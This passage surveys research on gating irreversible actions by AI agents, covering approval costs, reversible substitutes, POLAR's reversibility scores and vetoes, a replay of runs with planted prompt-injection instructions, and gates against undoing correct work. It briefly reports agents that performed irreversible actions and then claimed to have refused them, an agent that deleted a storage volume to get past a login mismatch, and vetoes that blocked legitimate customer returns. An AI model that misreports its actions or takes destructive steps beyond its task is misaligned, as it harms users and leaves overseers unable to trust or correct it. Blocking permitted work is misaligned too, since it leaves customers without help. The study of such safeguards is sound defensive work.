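Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the notice to the client is wrong, the manager would catch half of such errors, and a wrong notice would cost the firm £3,000. Asking the manager then saves £30 on average, far more than a minute of her time costs. Printing a page is just as irreversible, but a mistake would cost only a few pence, so asking her would be a waste.

Irreversibility alone is therefore a poor reason to interrupt someone. Conversely, Waghmare and Sufi note that a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. They do not offer their classes as a replacement for judging severity. The value of q may also fall if a person gets so many requests that she stops reading them.

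### Refusing, or substituting a reversible action

Refusal is appropriate when a call is outside the agent's authority or nobody is available to approve it. The software that passes the call on has to do the refusing. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when not to act, describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused it. A user who relied on the agent's report would not know there was anything to repair.

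The agent can continue the task by substituting a reversible action for an irreversible one. It can save the notice as a draft instead of sending it, or detach the volume from its machine instead of deleting it. STRATUS, the cloud repair system described earlier, does this when it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The substitute usually leaves the job incomplete (a detached volume still costs money, for example), but somebody can finish it later.

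The model can propose the substitute itself. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a guardrail program flags a call and gives the agent feedback. The agent may then refuse the request or revise the call, and the guardrail checks any revision. This second check matters because a model working around an obstacle may choose a worse action. The PocketOS agent, for instance, responded to a mismatch in login details by deleting a storage volume.

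*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* offers a finer set of responses: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the call, defer it until a condition holds, and roll back. It treats a refusal as an indefinite pause. The architecture also requires explicit authorization before any action that nobody can compensate for. Its policy engine has passed separate tests, but the full architecture has not yet been tested with live agents.

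### How POLAR scores a call

POLAR, by Kang and colleagues, decides automatically whether to let a call through. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches its catalogue for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change, and scores each step between 0 and 1. The score depends on five tiers, which match the questions curators answer when they classify a tool.

| Tier | Relation in the catalogue | Score of the step |
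| --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | Another tool exactly undoes this one | w |
| T2 | The tool can reverse its own effect while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates for it at a known loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The call has an effect on an outside party | 0 |

Here w is the curator's confidence in the entry, and the loss is a number below 1 that the curator assigns to costs such as a cancellation fee. The whole sequence π gets the score of its weakest step:

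φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over all steps u in π

In an invented example, reversing a change to an airline booking takes two steps. The first restores the baggage allowance and scores 0.95. The second rebooks the old flight, with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. POLAR rejects the change because the lower score, 0.72, is below its threshold of 0.80.

If the curator had set the loss at 0.1, the second step would have scored 0.81 and the call would have gone through. Kang and colleagues examined 979 approved sequences and found only four scores: 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. About a tenth of the approvals were at 0.81, just above the threshold. In a separate test, 37 per cent of the airline decisions had an option that met a threshold of 0.80, but only 18 per cent had one that met 0.85.

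Taking the minimum ensures that one irreversible step brings the score to zero, however good the other steps are. The drawback is that small risks don't add up. A sequence of ten steps that each score 0.85 also scores 0.85. If the scores were independent probabilities that each step works, the chance that all ten work would be 0.85¹⁰, about 0.20. POLAR does add up losses, but uses the total only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

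The score also measures only whether the catalogue contains a way to undo the change. POLAR doesn't run the inverse steps or check whether the customer asked for the change.

Kang and colleagues wrote three policies for handling a low score: veto the call, ask the user to confirm it, or only log it. Before asking, the second policy searches the user's last three messages for words such as "yes" or "proceed" and skips the question if it finds one, so a "yes" to an unrelated question could pass as consent. Only the veto has usable results, because the surviving records of the other two policies conflict.

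### What POLAR's vetoes cost

Kang and colleagues tested the veto with six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Each model did 150 runs on each set of tasks with POLAR and 150 without it. The table gives the mean reward, a measure of task success from 0 to 1, without POLAR and then with it. The last two rows show the two models with the highest average rewards without POLAR.

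| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

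The reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations, but many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. When Kang and colleagues compared only matching runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in reward was entirely above zero in four combinations and entirely below it in four others.

For the two strongest models, the reward fell in five of six combinations. A plausible but unproven explanation is that weak agents often make wrong changes, some of which a veto stops, while stronger agents make more correct changes that a veto could block. The evidence covers only six models, and rewards that start near zero have little room to fall. All six models are well below the best models of 2026, so their results are weak evidence of how POLAR would affect those.

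POLAR's most frequent vetoes explain the retail losses more concretely. They included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which its catalogue puts in T5 because they affect outside parties. POLAR blocked 150 returns with gpt-oss-120B alone. Customers who ask for a return want that effect, so an agent that may not process returns cannot help them.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the search for inverses mattered by limiting the catalogue to T1 for Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks. No airline tool has a T1 entry, so POLAR vetoed nearly every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. On this evidence, the gain may come simply from stopping a weak agent from changing things.

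These results don't measure how much harm the vetoes prevented, because nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless. A veto that stopped a disastrous booking looks the same in the logs as one that stopped a routine return. Reward could even fall while safety improved.

A gate does not have to lower success, however. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which checks selected calls against the company's policy and the facts of the conversation. With JevAct, all eight agents tested solved more telecom tasks, counting either tasks solved in at least one of three runs or tasks solved in all three. The results are not directly comparable with POLAR's because the agents and set-up differ. But a check of whether a return is allowed would let through the legitimate returns that POLAR blocked.

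### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often different rules would interrupt a user by working out which calls in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have needed approval under each rule. Nobody had interfered with 1,209 of the runs. The other 949 contained planted instructions, and 47 of the attacks succeeded.

Waghmare and Sufi could link the success of 29 of the 47 attacks to a particular call. The table shows how many of those 29 calls each rule would have required approval for. The last column counts the runs without interference that originally succeeded and would have needed no approval.

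| Rule | Attack calls caught, of 29 | Requests in runs without interference | Successful runs with no request, of 770 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask about every call that writes | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Session guard, with web reading treated as harmless | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The session guard caught 11 more attack calls than the read/write rule and made only nine more requests. It caught all 11 because it treated web requests as possible leaks. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web reading as harmless instead, the guard caught the same number as the read/write rule. The replay supports watching what agents send out when they read, but it offers no evidence that the other parts of the guard catch more attacks.

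The nine extra requests are also a bigger burden than the total suggests, because they all fell in 97 of the 1,209 runs without interference. In those 97 runs, requests rose from 76 to 85, or by 12 per cent. The other 1,112 runs came from τ²-bench, where the two rules always made the same number of requests and nobody had planted any instructions. The increase came from tasks in the chat program Slack, where requests rose from 34 to 47 in 21 runs, while office tasks had four fewer. All 11 additional catches were also in Slack. A firm whose agents work mainly in a chat program should expect a noticeably larger burden than the overall figure implies.

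Both rules would interrupt most ordinary work, since about 85 per cent of the successful runs would have included at least one request for approval. The replay also cannot show what would happen after a request, because the recorded agent carried on without waiting for an answer. A real agent might have acted differently after a refusal, and a real user might have approved the attack.

Saving prior state can reduce the guard's requests, but it sometimes removes the most useful ones. In the replay, 15 additions to files would not have triggered requests if the software had saved a copy first, because they would then have qualified as restorable. Fourteen of the 15 came from runs with planted instructions. None was among the 29 attack calls, but a user might still want to know about an unexpected change to her file, even a reversible one.

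### A gate on the undo itself

An undo can be the irreversible mistake. If a user wrongly tells an agent that its work is faulty, the agent may apologise and reverse something that was correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied such false accusations and tried three ways of limiting the damage, using GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3:

- An instruction told the agent not to roll back, delete or reverse verified work without new evidence that it could check in its workspace.
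- A gate intercepted those destructive calls.
- A second gate did so only when the recent conversation suggested that the agent had confessed to a mistake it hadn't made, or had failed to recognise the evidence.

The gate on all destructive calls reduced over-correction (unneeded changes to correct work) by about 72 per cent, and the gate that monitored the conversation reduced it by about 74 per cent. This experiment measured the damage directly, unlike the POLAR experiment. The instruction helped agents reject the accusation, while the gate that monitored the conversation prevented damage even after an agent had accepted it.

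A declared inverse doesn't remove this risk, because it reverses a correct action as reliably as a wrong one. If the Alder manager had meant the whole project, but a colleague had told the agent that she meant only the first phase, every inverse in the catalogue could have run perfectly and left the firm with the wrong result. When an undo would itself be hard to reverse, the software can take the same precautions as for any other action, starting with a copy of the current state.
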